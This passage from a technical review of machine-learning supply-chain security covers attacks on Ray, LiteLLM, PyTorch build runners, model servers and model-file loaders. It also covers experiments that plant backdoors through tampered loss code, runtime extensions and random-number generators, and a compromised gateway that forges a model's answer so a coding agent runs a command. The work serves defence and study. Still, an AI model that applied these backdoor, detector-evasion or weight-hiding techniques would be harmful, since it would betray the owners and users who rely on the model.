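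Ray's current documentation describes a staged move to authentication by default. Version 2.59 turns authentication on for a new cluster that a script starts on the user's own machine. Someone who starts the head machine by hand without a token still gets an open cluster, but Ray now logs a warning. Version 2.61 extends the requirement to every cluster. According to its documentation, the head machine will not start until a token exists or the operator explicitly disables the check.

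The platform supplier can also provide the isolation. Red Hat isolates Ray clusters by default in OpenShift AI 3.0, so researchers do not have to set it up themselves. This is consistent with Anyscale's view that isolation belongs outside Ray, and it addresses Oligo's objection that the people writing training scripts are the wrong ones to provide it.

Anyscale was partly right to worry about false confidence. The token is one shared secret that does not expire, and Ray stores it as plain text in the user's home directory. Malware that copies files from that directory, as the torchtriton program did, could steal it. The token also lets a requester in without identifying them, and Ray does not restrict what one developer can do to another's jobs on the same cluster. Even so, both ShadowRay campaigns depended on sending jobs to strangers' machines in bulk, and a required token would have stopped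 those requests.

### A web browser inside the trusted network

A second flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, weakens the argument that a private network is enough protection. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where only local programs should be able to submit jobs. But a web browser is a local program that runs code from every site the developer visits, so a malicious site could submit jobs through it.

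Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making a request. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that this failed because Firefox and Safari let a script on a web page change the header. Browsers also normally restrict communication between sites, but attackers could get around this by pointing their own domain name at the developer's machine, a technique called DNS rebinding, so that the browser treated the two as the same site. A developer who opened a malicious page, or was merely shown a malicious advertisement, could then have commands run on their machine. The attack did not work in Chrome, which did not let scripts change the header.

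Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act. The listing confirms that attacks occurred but does not identify the victims. An internet scan would not have counted any of these laptops, because the request came from inside the machine.

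### Kubeflow and Jupyter

Criminals had mined cryptocurrency on machine-learning clusters years before ShadowRay, which Oligo called the first known exploitation of AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. In 2020 Microsoft described a campaign against Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. Kubeflow's dashboard was private by default, but some operators had opened it to the internet, apparently for convenience, and attackers used it to start miners on tens of clusters. Oligo's claim holds only if the exposed dashboards count as configuration mistakes and Ray's missing login counts as a vulnerability, and Anyscale denied that the missing login was a vulnerability.

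In a second campaign, which Microsoft described in 2021, the attackers submitted jobs that ran inside official images of the TensorFlow framework. A rule that allowed only approved images would have let these jobs through, because the images were genuine and only the commands run inside them came from the attackers. Stopping the jobs would also have required restricting who could submit them.

Ray's new default can be compared with that of Jupyter, the most common notebook server. For years Jupyter has created a token at startup and refused visitors who lack it. Some owners switch the token off, and attackers look for their servers. In 2023 the security company Cado described Qubitstrike, a campaign in which attackers entered open Jupyter servers, installed cryptocurrency miners and searched for cloud credentials. A safe default therefore reduces the number of open servers but doesn't eliminate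 them, because people who find the token inconvenient can remove it. Jupyter users work interactively and see the login often. Ray operators have to copy one token to every machine in a cluster, so they may be just as tempted to switch it off.

### The LiteLLM gateway

In 2026, attackers hijacked LiteLLM packages and separately exploited flaws in genuine releases on running servers. Companies use LiteLLM's proxy as a gateway to model providers. Unlike a Ray cluster, the gateway was designed to identify its callers, and it checks each caller's key before passing on the call.

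One flaw, CVE-2026-42208, allowed SQL injection in the code that performs this check, so an attacker could send text that the database would execute as part of a command instead of treating it as data. Because the flaw was in the authentication code, an attacker needed no valid key to exploit it. The database also holds the proxy's provider keys. In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig reported targeted attacks 36 hours after the flaw became public. According to NVD, CISA added the flaw to its list on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May.

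The second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections, and the gateway starts some of these servers as programs on its own machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two functions for previewing a server accepted its complete configuration from the user, including the command to start it, so a user could substitute a different command and the gateway would run it. The flaw was present from version 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed attackers were exploiting it, and NVD dates CISA's listing of the flaw to 8 June, with a deadline of 22 June.

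Delaying updates helps protect against malicious releases, but it also delays security fixes. After the hijacking in March, a careful team might have frozen LiteLLM at the last clean release before 1.82.7 and waited before accepting anything new, but that release contained the command-injection flaw. Attacks began 36 hours after the flaw was disclosed, so a team that waits a week to install the fix leaves its gateway exposed for most of that week. Automatically exempting security fixes from the waiting period would help, but an attacker with a stolen publishing token could describe a malicious release as a security fix. Someone therefore has to judge each urgent release quickly.

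### Valid commands from the wrong people

In all these attacks the tool carried out a well-formed command correctly. The unsafe part was the evidence on which it accepted the command:

| System | What it accepted as permission | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's job interface | A connection to the dashboard | Runs a job for a requester it has not identified [H-1, H-3] |
| Ray on a laptop, before 2.52.0 | A request that did not look like a browser's | Runs a job that a web page submitted [H-1, H-3] |
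| Exposed Kubeflow dashboard | A connection to the dashboard | Runs a job for an outsider in an approved image [H-1, H-3] |
| Jupyter with its token switched off | A connection to the server | Runs code for someone other than the owner [H-1, H-3] |
| LiteLLM's key check | The result of a check that the request could tamper with | Acts on a database command that a stranger wrote [H-3] |
| LiteLLM's server preview | Any valid key | Starts a program for a user entitled only to call models [H-1, H-3] |

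The last row needs a different remedy from the others because the gateway had already identified the requester but did not limit what that requester could order. Ray's token leaves the same gap, because everyone who holds it can do everything. A scheduler shared by several teams therefore also needs to restrict each identified requester to the jobs they have permission to run, and to the machines and credentials assigned to them. Ray's maintainers advise separate clusters for work that needs this kind of isolation.

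The evidence is strongest that the attackers wanted computing power. Mining software appeared in both Ray campaigns, and rival groups fought over the same machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rent of one A100, a graphics processor widely used for training, at three to four dollars an hour, so a thief can profit from mining that would lose money for a paying customer. The evidence that the attackers also wanted credentials is weaker. They searched for them and took some, and a key to a cloud account or a model provider gives access to more computing power.

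This picture depends partly on which attacks are easy to notice. Miners are easy to detect, as one was in the Ultralytics attack, but copying a checkpoint or editing a training script takes one short job. Both Ray reports also come from a company that sells protection for running software, and the researchers looked mainly for signs of attacks they already knew. They did not compare any model's weights with what its training should have produced. An attacker who changed a model and left would have added a brief entry to a job history that the owners were not reading.

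## Intrusion tests and vulnerability studies

Security researchers break into machine-learning tools with the owner's consent or under a bounty programme that pays for reports, and they warn the makers before publishing. These tests show that an attack was possible but, unlike incident reports, not that anyone else carried it out. They also do not show how common such weaknesses are, because researchers choose targets that are likely to yield findings.

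### The build machines of PyTorch and TensorFlow

PyTorch and TensorFlow keep their code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions to test proposed changes. The tests run on computers called runners, which GitHub supplies, but a project can also connect its own machine as a self-hosted runner. Machine-learning projects often do this because their tests need more computing power than GitHub's runners offer. The project is then responsible for securing the machine, and GitHub advises against connecting self-hosted runners to public repositories.

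Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, and the proposal can include new instructions for the tests. Under GitHub's default settings in 2023, those instructions could run on the project's own machines, and they needed a maintainer's approval only if the author had never contributed to the project.

In the summer of 2023, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski looked for projects with this combination of settings. Stawinski described their attack on PyTorch in a January 2024 post. They first fixed a typo in a PyTorch document. Once a maintainer accepted the fix, they counted as contributors, and the code in their next pull request ran on three PyTorch machines without approval. These machines were not wiped between jobs, so the researchers' program stayed on them and waited for one of PyTorch's own jobs to arrive with a token that could write to the repository.

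With that token, the researchers added Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release to show that they could have replaced its files. They then copied two longer-lived tokens, which gave access to more than 93 repositories, and Amazon keys that could upload PyTorch releases. They also deleted the records of their own runs, though Stawinski doubted that anyone would have noticed them, since PyTorch's automation typically started more than ten runs an hour.

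Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* (2024) describes a similar way to compromise TensorFlow. The two researchers inferred it from public logs and settings but did not test it, for fear of disrupting Google's systems. The job that uploaded TensorFlow's packages to PyPI ran on a self-hosted runner, so an intruder on that runner could have copied the upload token. Google accepted the report as critical.

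Google closed the route in August 2023, the month of the report, by requiring approval for every outside proposal. TensorFlow also made the tokens on self-hosted runners read-only. PyTorch's fix took longer. Meta, which handled the PyTorch report, declared the problem mitigated in October, but the researchers disagreed. PyTorch had kept its approval rule and added other controls, which Stawinski had not examined closely enough to judge. Khan and Stawinski received $5,500 for their work. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had received $10,000 after reaching one PyTorch runner earlier that year, though his access was much more limited.

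The weakness also existed outside machine learning. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) reported it in GitHub's own infrastructure, where an intruder could very probably have altered the images from which GitHub builds its runners. Praetorian says the whole campaign produced dozens of reports and earned over $250,000 in bounties, so many projects shared the weakness. But a search for one weakness can't establish what proportion of projects had it. The routes found in 2023 are no longer current, but criminals have since used a related one, a misconfigured workflow in Trivy, to obtain LiteLLM's upload token.

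If a criminal had used the PyTorch attack path, the unsafe control action would have been the release pipeline publishing a build whose contents differ from the reviewed source [H-1]. Under the pipeline's process model, one accepted correction was enough for its author to be trusted with the project's machines. A constraint that leaves the remedy open would be that *a machine that still holds anything left behind by an outsider's code must not run a job that carries the project's credentials.* Wiping the runner after every job meets this constraint without relying on anyone's judgement, whereas requiring a maintainer's approval meets it only if the maintainer reads the proposed change carefully.

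### Commercial platforms entered with valid logins

Many companies rent their MLOps tooling as a single service that combines notebooks, computing power and a model registry. X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request, asked what an intruder could do on such a service with somebody else's login. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, summarise a white paper of January 2025 on three platforms:

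| Platform | How the attacker gets a login | What the attacker takes |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into authorising the attacker's session | Models |
| BigML | Finds a key in a public code repository | Private datasets |
| Google's Vertex AI | Copies a token from an engineer's workstation | Models |

The white paper *Towards Secure MLOps* also covers the poisoning of training data. It calls these platforms "vulnerable" to attackers with valid credentials. The thefts used the platforms' ordinary functions, so the suppliers had no programming mistake to correct. If a data scientist can download a model, a thief with her login can too. Hawkins and Thompson's more useful finding is that defenders had few ways to notice such misuse, because public rules for detecting it were lacking. They released a tool, MLOKit, that lets defenders rehearse the attacks but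 presumably also makes them easier for criminals.

The second study, Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, moved from theft to tampering. It describes seven scenarios on Azure Machine Learning, Amazon's SageMaker and the experiment tracker MLflow, all of which the team had performed for clients. They are therefore better evidence about working companies than a laboratory demonstration, although Hawkins does not say how many clients the team tested or how often it failed.

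In one scenario, the testers found a token on a shared drive that gave access to a company's source code, and used it to change a project file. The training environment automatically fetched the new version, as such environments often do, and ran the testers' command. The job scheduler thus ran a job for someone with no right to use the cluster [H-1, H-3]. The scheduler's login check would not have stopped this, because the job came from the usual repository.

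In another scenario, the attacker replaced a model listed in SageMaker's registry. Stealing the model had required only read access, whereas replacing it required write access to the storage that held the file, but still only read access to the registry. The registry could therefore still list the model as approved after its file had changed, and the model server would serve a file that reviewers had not approved [H-1, H-2]. To prevent this, the server would have to compare the file with a fingerprint taken at approval and kept somewhere the storage credentials give no access to.

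The replacement file ran a command when a server loaded it. Hawkins calls the replacement "model poisoning", although it did not teach the model any hidden behaviour. IBM's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), the slides for a conference talk on the work, lists new detection rules for Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker.

### Flaws in model servers and gateways

A large model often runs as several processes that exchange Python objects. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is a convenient way to send them. Deserialising (rebuilding) a pickled object can run code that the sender placed in the message, so a program should do it only with messages from a trusted sender.

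In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled any data it received over a connection using ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who had sent it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that they then found nearly identical code in other model servers. The faulty file in SGLang begins with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. The table combines Oligo's dates with severity scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, from The Hacker News (2025) and DigiconAsia.

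| Server | Identifier | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 or 9.3 | May 2025, in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Not stated | June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | None | Incomplete as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | None | None as of November 2025 |

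Two of the flaws have two scores because assessors rated them differently. vLLM's fix made a newer engine the default but left the flaw in the old one, so an operator who switches back is vulnerable again. The flaws in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve are harder to track because they are not on the official vulnerability list that some scanners use.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them clearly on production model servers. Not all of these are necessarily vulnerable, since ZeroMQ can carry messages in safer formats. If one is vulnerable, the unsafe control action would be the model server running code from a sender it has not identified [H-1, H-3]. Ray also accepted commands from unidentified senders, but its developers intended that interface to run code, whereas these servers' developers intended only to pass data.

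Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a series of small flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the Triton compiler in the 2022 PyTorch incident. An error message revealed the name of a private block of memory that the server's parts used to communicate. A separate function let clients name a block of memory for their own data, but the server did not check that the block was theirs. An outsider could use the leaked name to read and alter the private block, and from there take over the server. Wiz withheld the details of that last step.

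Wiz reported three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool* gives their severity scores as 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports more than a dozen Triton flaws in the same NVIDIA advisory.

Two other Triton flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, scored 9.8 each and affect versions up to 25.06. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes them as a way to crash the server and cites Wiz's work as the reason to think a takeover is realistic. The flaws with the higher score therefore have the weaker demonstration. The researcher who found them chose Triton because it was eligible for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, so the cluster of findings in one summer partly reflects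 where people were looking.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how an ordinary user of LiteLLM's gateway could become its administrator. Each user's key could carry a list meant to restrict which functions it could use. One part of the gateway instead gave the key access to any function on the list, and users could write their own lists. A second flaw let a user who reached the right function change their own role to administrator. A third let code submitted as a content filter escape its restrictions and control the machine. Obsidian rated the chain of flaws 9.9.

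Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February 2026, and LiteLLM did not have the full set of fixes until version 1.83.14 on 25 April. A team that froze its LiteLLM version after the March hijacking therefore remained exposed to these flaws as well as the command-injection flaw.

Obsidian also showed that an attacker who controls the gateway could run commands on a developer's machine. The researchers connected a developer's coding agent, Claude Code, to its model through a compromised gateway. When the developer typed a one-word greeting, the gateway replaced the model's answer with a forged instruction to run a command. It also altered the information that the agent's safety check relied on, and the developer's machine ran the command. The unsafe control action is that the gateway delivers an answer the model did not give. H-2 does not cover this because the weights are untouched, so an analyst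 would need a fourth hazard, in which users or agents receive output that the approved model did not produce. An intruder in a Triton server could cause the same hazard.

### Model files that run code

Developers have tried to replace pickle with formats that hold only data. Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, and Skops, a library for saving models from the scikit-learn toolkit, both describe a model in JSON, a plain-text data format. Keras also has a setting named `safe_mode`. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined these two because their makers presented them as secure. The researchers found six ways for a model file to run an attacker's code as it loaded:

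| Product | Identifier | Severity | Mistake | Fixed by version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | A file could name an arbitrary Python function as part of the model | 3.9 |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 | A file could misuse Keras's own functions, for example to switch safe mode off | 3.11.3 |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Safe mode had no effect on an older file format, and no warning appeared | 3.11.3 |
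| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 | The safety check ignored a field that the loader used | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 | The safety check relied on a field that the loader ignored | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | One function silently fell back on a pickle-based loader | 0.13.0 |

JSON contains no code, but these loaders use it as instructions for building Python objects, so the protection depends on how strictly they limit what a file may build. Google's security team declined to treat the older-format problem as a security flaw because it considered safe mode too unreliable to serve as a security boundary. The team told the researchers that "models are code", but the Keras team still fixed the problem.

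With permission from Hugging Face, the researchers uploaded their test files several weeks after the flaws became public. The site marked two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It marked harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a custom layer. Among 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contact.

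The unsafe control action is that a model server, or a researcher's notebook, loads a file whose contents nobody has checked [H-1, H-3]. The process model behind it records the file as harmless data, and the "Safe" label confirms the mistake. A constraint on the feedback would be: *a scanner must not report a file as safe unless it has examined that type of file.*

### What the vulnerability counts measure

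Recent studies of vulnerabilities in machine-learning software give totals from eight to 312,868 because they counted different things. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,157 reports from public databases, a bounty platform and security companies. They removed old, irrelevant and duplicate reports, reviewed the rest manually, and kept 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects. Only 98 were specific to language models, and the rest were familiar mistakes such as missing access checks.

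Logging and operations tools averaged 11.3 flaws per project, training frameworks 7.4 and model servers 2.3. The bounty platform huntr supplied 348 of the 529 flaws, so the averages depend heavily on which projects attracted bounty hunters and do not show that model servers are the safest of the three.

Before Digregorio and colleagues started work, nobody had registered a flaw in Keras's newer file format. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) later searched the official catalogue for flaws that fitted its threat model, and found seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. The lower count doesn't mean that PyTorch is safer, because loading a complete PyTorch model through pickle can run code by design, and a search for registered flaws tends to miss dangers that developers accept.

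Most security problems never get an official identifier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% of them had an identifier. Many of those discussions may be questions or repeats, so the total is not an estimate of the number of flaws. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 897 different identifiers in the GitHub issues of 94 machine-learning projects. An issue can mention a flaw in any dependency, so the projects themselves did not necessarily contain all 897 flaws.

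Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 language-model services open to the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. A few products, including Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services. People use these mainly to run models or build applications on them, so the figure is weak evidence about training clusters.

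Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, studied how often the same flaw recurs. Among 251 flaws disclosed since January 2024 in 18 projects, they found unsafe deserialisation during model loading nine times, in five projects. Such flaws can also recur without copied code. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two fine-tuning tools, both pass user-chosen add-on weights to PyTorch's unsafe loader, but through different code paths.

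The researchers then built a system of language-model agents that takes a published flaw and looks for equivalents in other projects. In a test with eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 candidates, 24 of them real. It has found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, 11 of which developers have acknowledged. A project with no registered flaws may therefore contain one already published for a rival tool, and attackers can search for such flaws the same way.

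## Experiments on what a compromised framework can do to a model

The attackers in the incidents above took credentials or computing power, and no published account of those incidents describes a changed model. Researchers have tested in controlled experiments whether software in the same position could change a model without its owner noticing. In most of these experiments, they try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a few altered pixels or a particular name. They measure the success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer) and the clean accuracy (the accuracy on ordinary inputs). An owner who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

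### Why training code is a strong position

Because the framework computes both the weight updates and the metrics the researcher uses to judge the run, it can apply a wrong update while the metrics look normal [H-2]. Someone who poisons a dataset has to get bad examples past whoever collects the data, and those examples stay in the files, where an inspector can find them later. Code inside the training process can instead create bad examples in memory, train on them and discard them.

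Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, demonstrate the in-memory tampering described earlier, which leaves the framework's files unchanged. In one example, a dependency changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0 for all code that uses it afterwards. A function in such a dependency can also change its caller's variables, including ones the caller never passed to it. This code makes no suspicious system calls and sends nothing over the network, so monitoring for either would miss it. When they counted, Hugging Face's transformers library had 305 direct and transitive dependencies, compared with 14 for requests, a common HTTP library.

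### A poisoned loss in numbers

Take a spam filter with two weights:

score = w × x + v × t

Here x is 1 if the message contains a known spam link and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if it contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. The filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5. Training without tampering has given w = 1 and v = 0, so messages with the link score 1 and the rest score 0. The weight v never changed because no training message contained the phrase.

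An attacker now changes the code that computes the loss. For each spam message, the new code makes a copy, adds the phrase and labels the copy as legitimate, with a target score of 0. It returns the average of the two squared errors:

loss = ½ × (error on the original)² + ½ × (error on the copy)²

The original still scores 1, which is correct, so its error is 0. The copy also scores 1, so its error is 1. The gradient is then 1 for both weights, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the framework lowers w to 0.9 and v to −0.1. Repeating the calculation gives:

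| Updates | w (also the score of ordinary spam) | v | Score of spam with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.750 | −0.299 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.719 | −0.497 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.991 | −0.985 | 0.006 |

After four updates, spam with the phrase gets through. Ordinary spam never scores below 0.71, so the filter blocks it throughout. Suppose the original filter judged 9,500 of 10,000 test messages correctly, and three of the spam messages it blocked contain the phrase. The new filter gets 9,497 right, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.97%. Two uncompromised training runs with different random seeds often differ by more than that.

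The loss curve could still reveal the attack, because the combined loss jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the poisoning starts. If the code reports only the error on the original messages, the curve rises to about 0.08 and then returns almost to zero. The attacker in this example had a spare weight. A real network has no weight reserved for an odd phrase, but it usually has enough spare capacity to learn one more rule.

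### Backdoors through the loss computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) carried out this attack on real networks in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Their attacker can change only the code that computes the loss in a shared codebase. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker knows roughly what the model is for but never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

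A blind attacker cannot tune the balance between the two errors by experiment, and a poor balance ruins either the backdoor or the main task. The malicious code therefore calculates the balance during training. It computes the gradient of each error separately and uses the weighted average of the two that has the smallest magnitude, which keeps either task from overwhelming the other.

The main experiments used ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Other experiments used photographs of people and film reviews.

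| Main task | Trigger and hidden behaviour | Clean accuracy without and with the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine pixels make any image a "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognise objects, trained further from an existing model | One pixel makes any image a "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | One pixel makes the model identify four chosen people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
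| Judge whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" makes any review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

In the film-review experiment, the attacker doesn't have to alter the input, because any review that mentions the director triggers the backdoor. The backdoored model classified 98% of those reviews as positive, but the model without the backdoor already classified 53% of them that way.

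Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained the model to pass defenders' tests. One of these, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small patch that pushes every image into one class. They added a third term to the loss that hid the patch from this search and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. At the time, the automated tests in three popular PyTorch codebases checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value.

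The attack slows training and uses more memory because each poisoned batch needs extra passes through the model. Poisoning only a tenth of the batches reduces this overhead considerably. The slowdown would reveal the attack only to a team that knew how long the run should take on its own machines. A laboratory that times its large runs closely may well know this, but a researcher adapting a model for the first time would not.

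Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed comparing the sequence of operations behind the loss with a signed reference copy at every step, since the extra errors change that sequence. The defence assumes the attacker controls only the loss code. A package with the access that Gao and colleagues describe could also tamper with the comparison. Code review is less reliable when the installed code differs from the reviewed code, as it did in the Ultralytics attack.

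### A malicious runtime extension

Runtimes, the engines that execute a model's arithmetic, accept third-party extensions, partly because no single project can support every type of processor. An extension often works directly on the memory that holds the weights and gradients, since copying the data would slow training. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, an engine that can both train and run models. They assume that the victim installs it as a performance package and that the extension shares a secret with an outside accomplice.

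The first attack strengthens a weak data-poisoning attack. The accomplice adds a mislabelled image to a public dataset. The image contains a trigger and a very faint noise pattern across all its pixels. The extension compares each training image with the noise pattern and identifies the marked one even after routine cropping or recolouring. It then removes the noise, adds the image to many later batches, and multiplies its gradient by five.

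Rahaman and colleagues tested this with ResNet18 on ImageNet and on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a single poisoned image and no extension, the trigger worked at most 3.2% of the time. With the extension, it worked 92.0% to 97.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the trigger. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 97% for all three datasets, but only CIFAR-10 reached it. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. Two tools that search datasets for poisoned examples found almost none when the poisoned share was 0.5% or lower.

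Rahaman and colleagues write that replaying the image 200 times at five times the strength raises its share of training from 0.02% to 20%. But one image among CIFAR-10's 50,000 is 0.002%, so the same 1,000-fold increase gives 2%. Either the set-up differed from the description or a much smaller share than reported was enough.

The second attack steals the hyperparameters, which may have taken a developer weeks of computing time to find. The extension reads them during training and encodes them as 14 bits, which identify one combination from an agreed list. At the end of training, it hides each bit by slightly changing a group of 1,024 weights. Anyone with the secret can read the settings from the published model. The researchers recovered every bit in all 57 runs, which covered five language models of up to seven billion weights. The changes barely affected how well the models predicted text.

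If the owner doesn't publish the model, the extension instead trains it to answer certain odd questions with code words, and nine questions revealed all the settings. Blocking the training cluster's network traffic would not stop either leak, because the secret leaves inside the finished model. An analyst who lists the places each secret could go, as suggested earlier, has to include that model.

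Five malware scanners detected nothing, although Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that the scanners had no rules for this kind of program. A detector based on the timing and activity of each layer did no better than chance. They suggest repeating sampled training steps with independent software, which should expose the first attack because an update computed from a replayed and amplified image would not match one recomputed from the approved data.

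Rahaman and colleagues first ran the attacks as ordinary Python scripts. The later ONNX Runtime tests gave identical figures because they started from the same saved models and used the same random seed, so they do not independently confirm the results. The extension's reach depends on the engine, and PyTorch gives its backend extensions access to less than ONNX Runtime does. The paper cites a 2024 compromise of LiteLLM to show that the threat is realistic, but the LiteLLM hijackings took place in 2026. The attackers stole credentials, so the case supports the assumption that malicious code can arrive this way but not the claim that criminals use it to alter training.

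### Random numbers during training

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and vary the images. The numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Anyone who can predict or choose the seed can do the same for the whole sequence.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed 13 frameworks and libraries and found little agreement on how to seed random number generators. PyTorch normally takes the seed from the operating system's source of randomness, Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and JAX requires the user to supply one. The developers test their generators lightly, mostly checking that the same seed gives the same output, and a generator rigged by an attacker would also pass that test.

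The weakest choices affect differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. TensorFlow Federated, which trains a model on data that stays with many participants, seeds some of this noise from the clock. The seed is precise to the microsecond, so a participant who can place the server's start within a ten-second window has about ten million seeds to try. The right seed reveals the noise, which the participant can then subtract without needing a malicious package. Only two of the 13 libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, can draw their noise from a cryptographically secure generator, and Opacus leaves this option off by default because it is slow.

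For malicious packages, Prabhu and colleagues mostly draw on earlier research, in which attackers controlled the random numbers to reorder the training data, skew a model against chosen classes, or make it look more robust than it was. They report no success rate of their own. In their one test attack, they altered the PyTorch function that sets initial weights so that it drew them from the wrong distribution. Their defence, RNGGuard, detected the change and restored the function. They then trained a network with the restored function for 25 epochs (passes through the data), and it reached 21.37% accuracy, against 21.09% with the original. The defence therefore does no harm, but they give no accuracy for the sabotaged model, so the damage remains unmeasured.

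RNGGuard works in two ways. The first analyses the source code to find functions that use random numbers, then gives them safe seeds or a safer generator. In ordinary training, this lengthened an epoch from 15 to 22 seconds. The second tests the numbers statistically as the program runs, which lengthened the epoch to 132 seconds. In private training, testing only every tenth sequence, in parallel with the training, cut an epoch from 571 seconds to 108, about twice the unprotected time.

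RNGGuard has to load before any of the libraries it protects, and it replaces their functions in memory, just as a malicious package would. The LiteLLM malware of 2026 ran whenever Python started, so similar malware could load before RNGGuard. Statistical tests can also miss an attack, because a sequence generated from a seed the attacker chose can have the expected distribution.

### Fixed noise in image generators

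*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the random numbers a finished model uses to generate pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text prompt. With some settings, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the picture. The paper assumes that a malicious package or container image has replaced the function that supplies the noise. The weights stay identical to the official release, so checking the model file against its fingerprint does not reveal the attack.

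The experiments covered three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with ten prompts and ten repetitions of each. A similarity score of 1 meant that two images matched exactly. When the attacker knew the prompt, every image matched the attacker's chosen one. Without the attack, the average score was about 0.18 for the two older versions and 0.40 for the newest. The attack worked even with settings that add fresh noise at every step, because a fixed seed controls that noise too.

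This result is not very surprising, since anyone who fixes the seed and repeats a prompt should get the same picture. The attacker can now search in advance for noise that gives an unwanted picture for a likely prompt. When the attacker didn't know the prompt, the similarity was only 0.222 at the usual setting, compared with 0.109 with the defence on. The abstract's claim that the attack works "independently of the user's prompt" therefore holds only weakly.

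You and colleagues also report that 98% to 100% of the images they had chosen to be indecent passed Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Their measure of how far the images strayed from the prompts is doubtful, because they describe it as a cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2, but report values of up to 2.6. A user who ran the same prompt twice would get the same picture twice and might well notice, although they call the attack "inherently undetectable".

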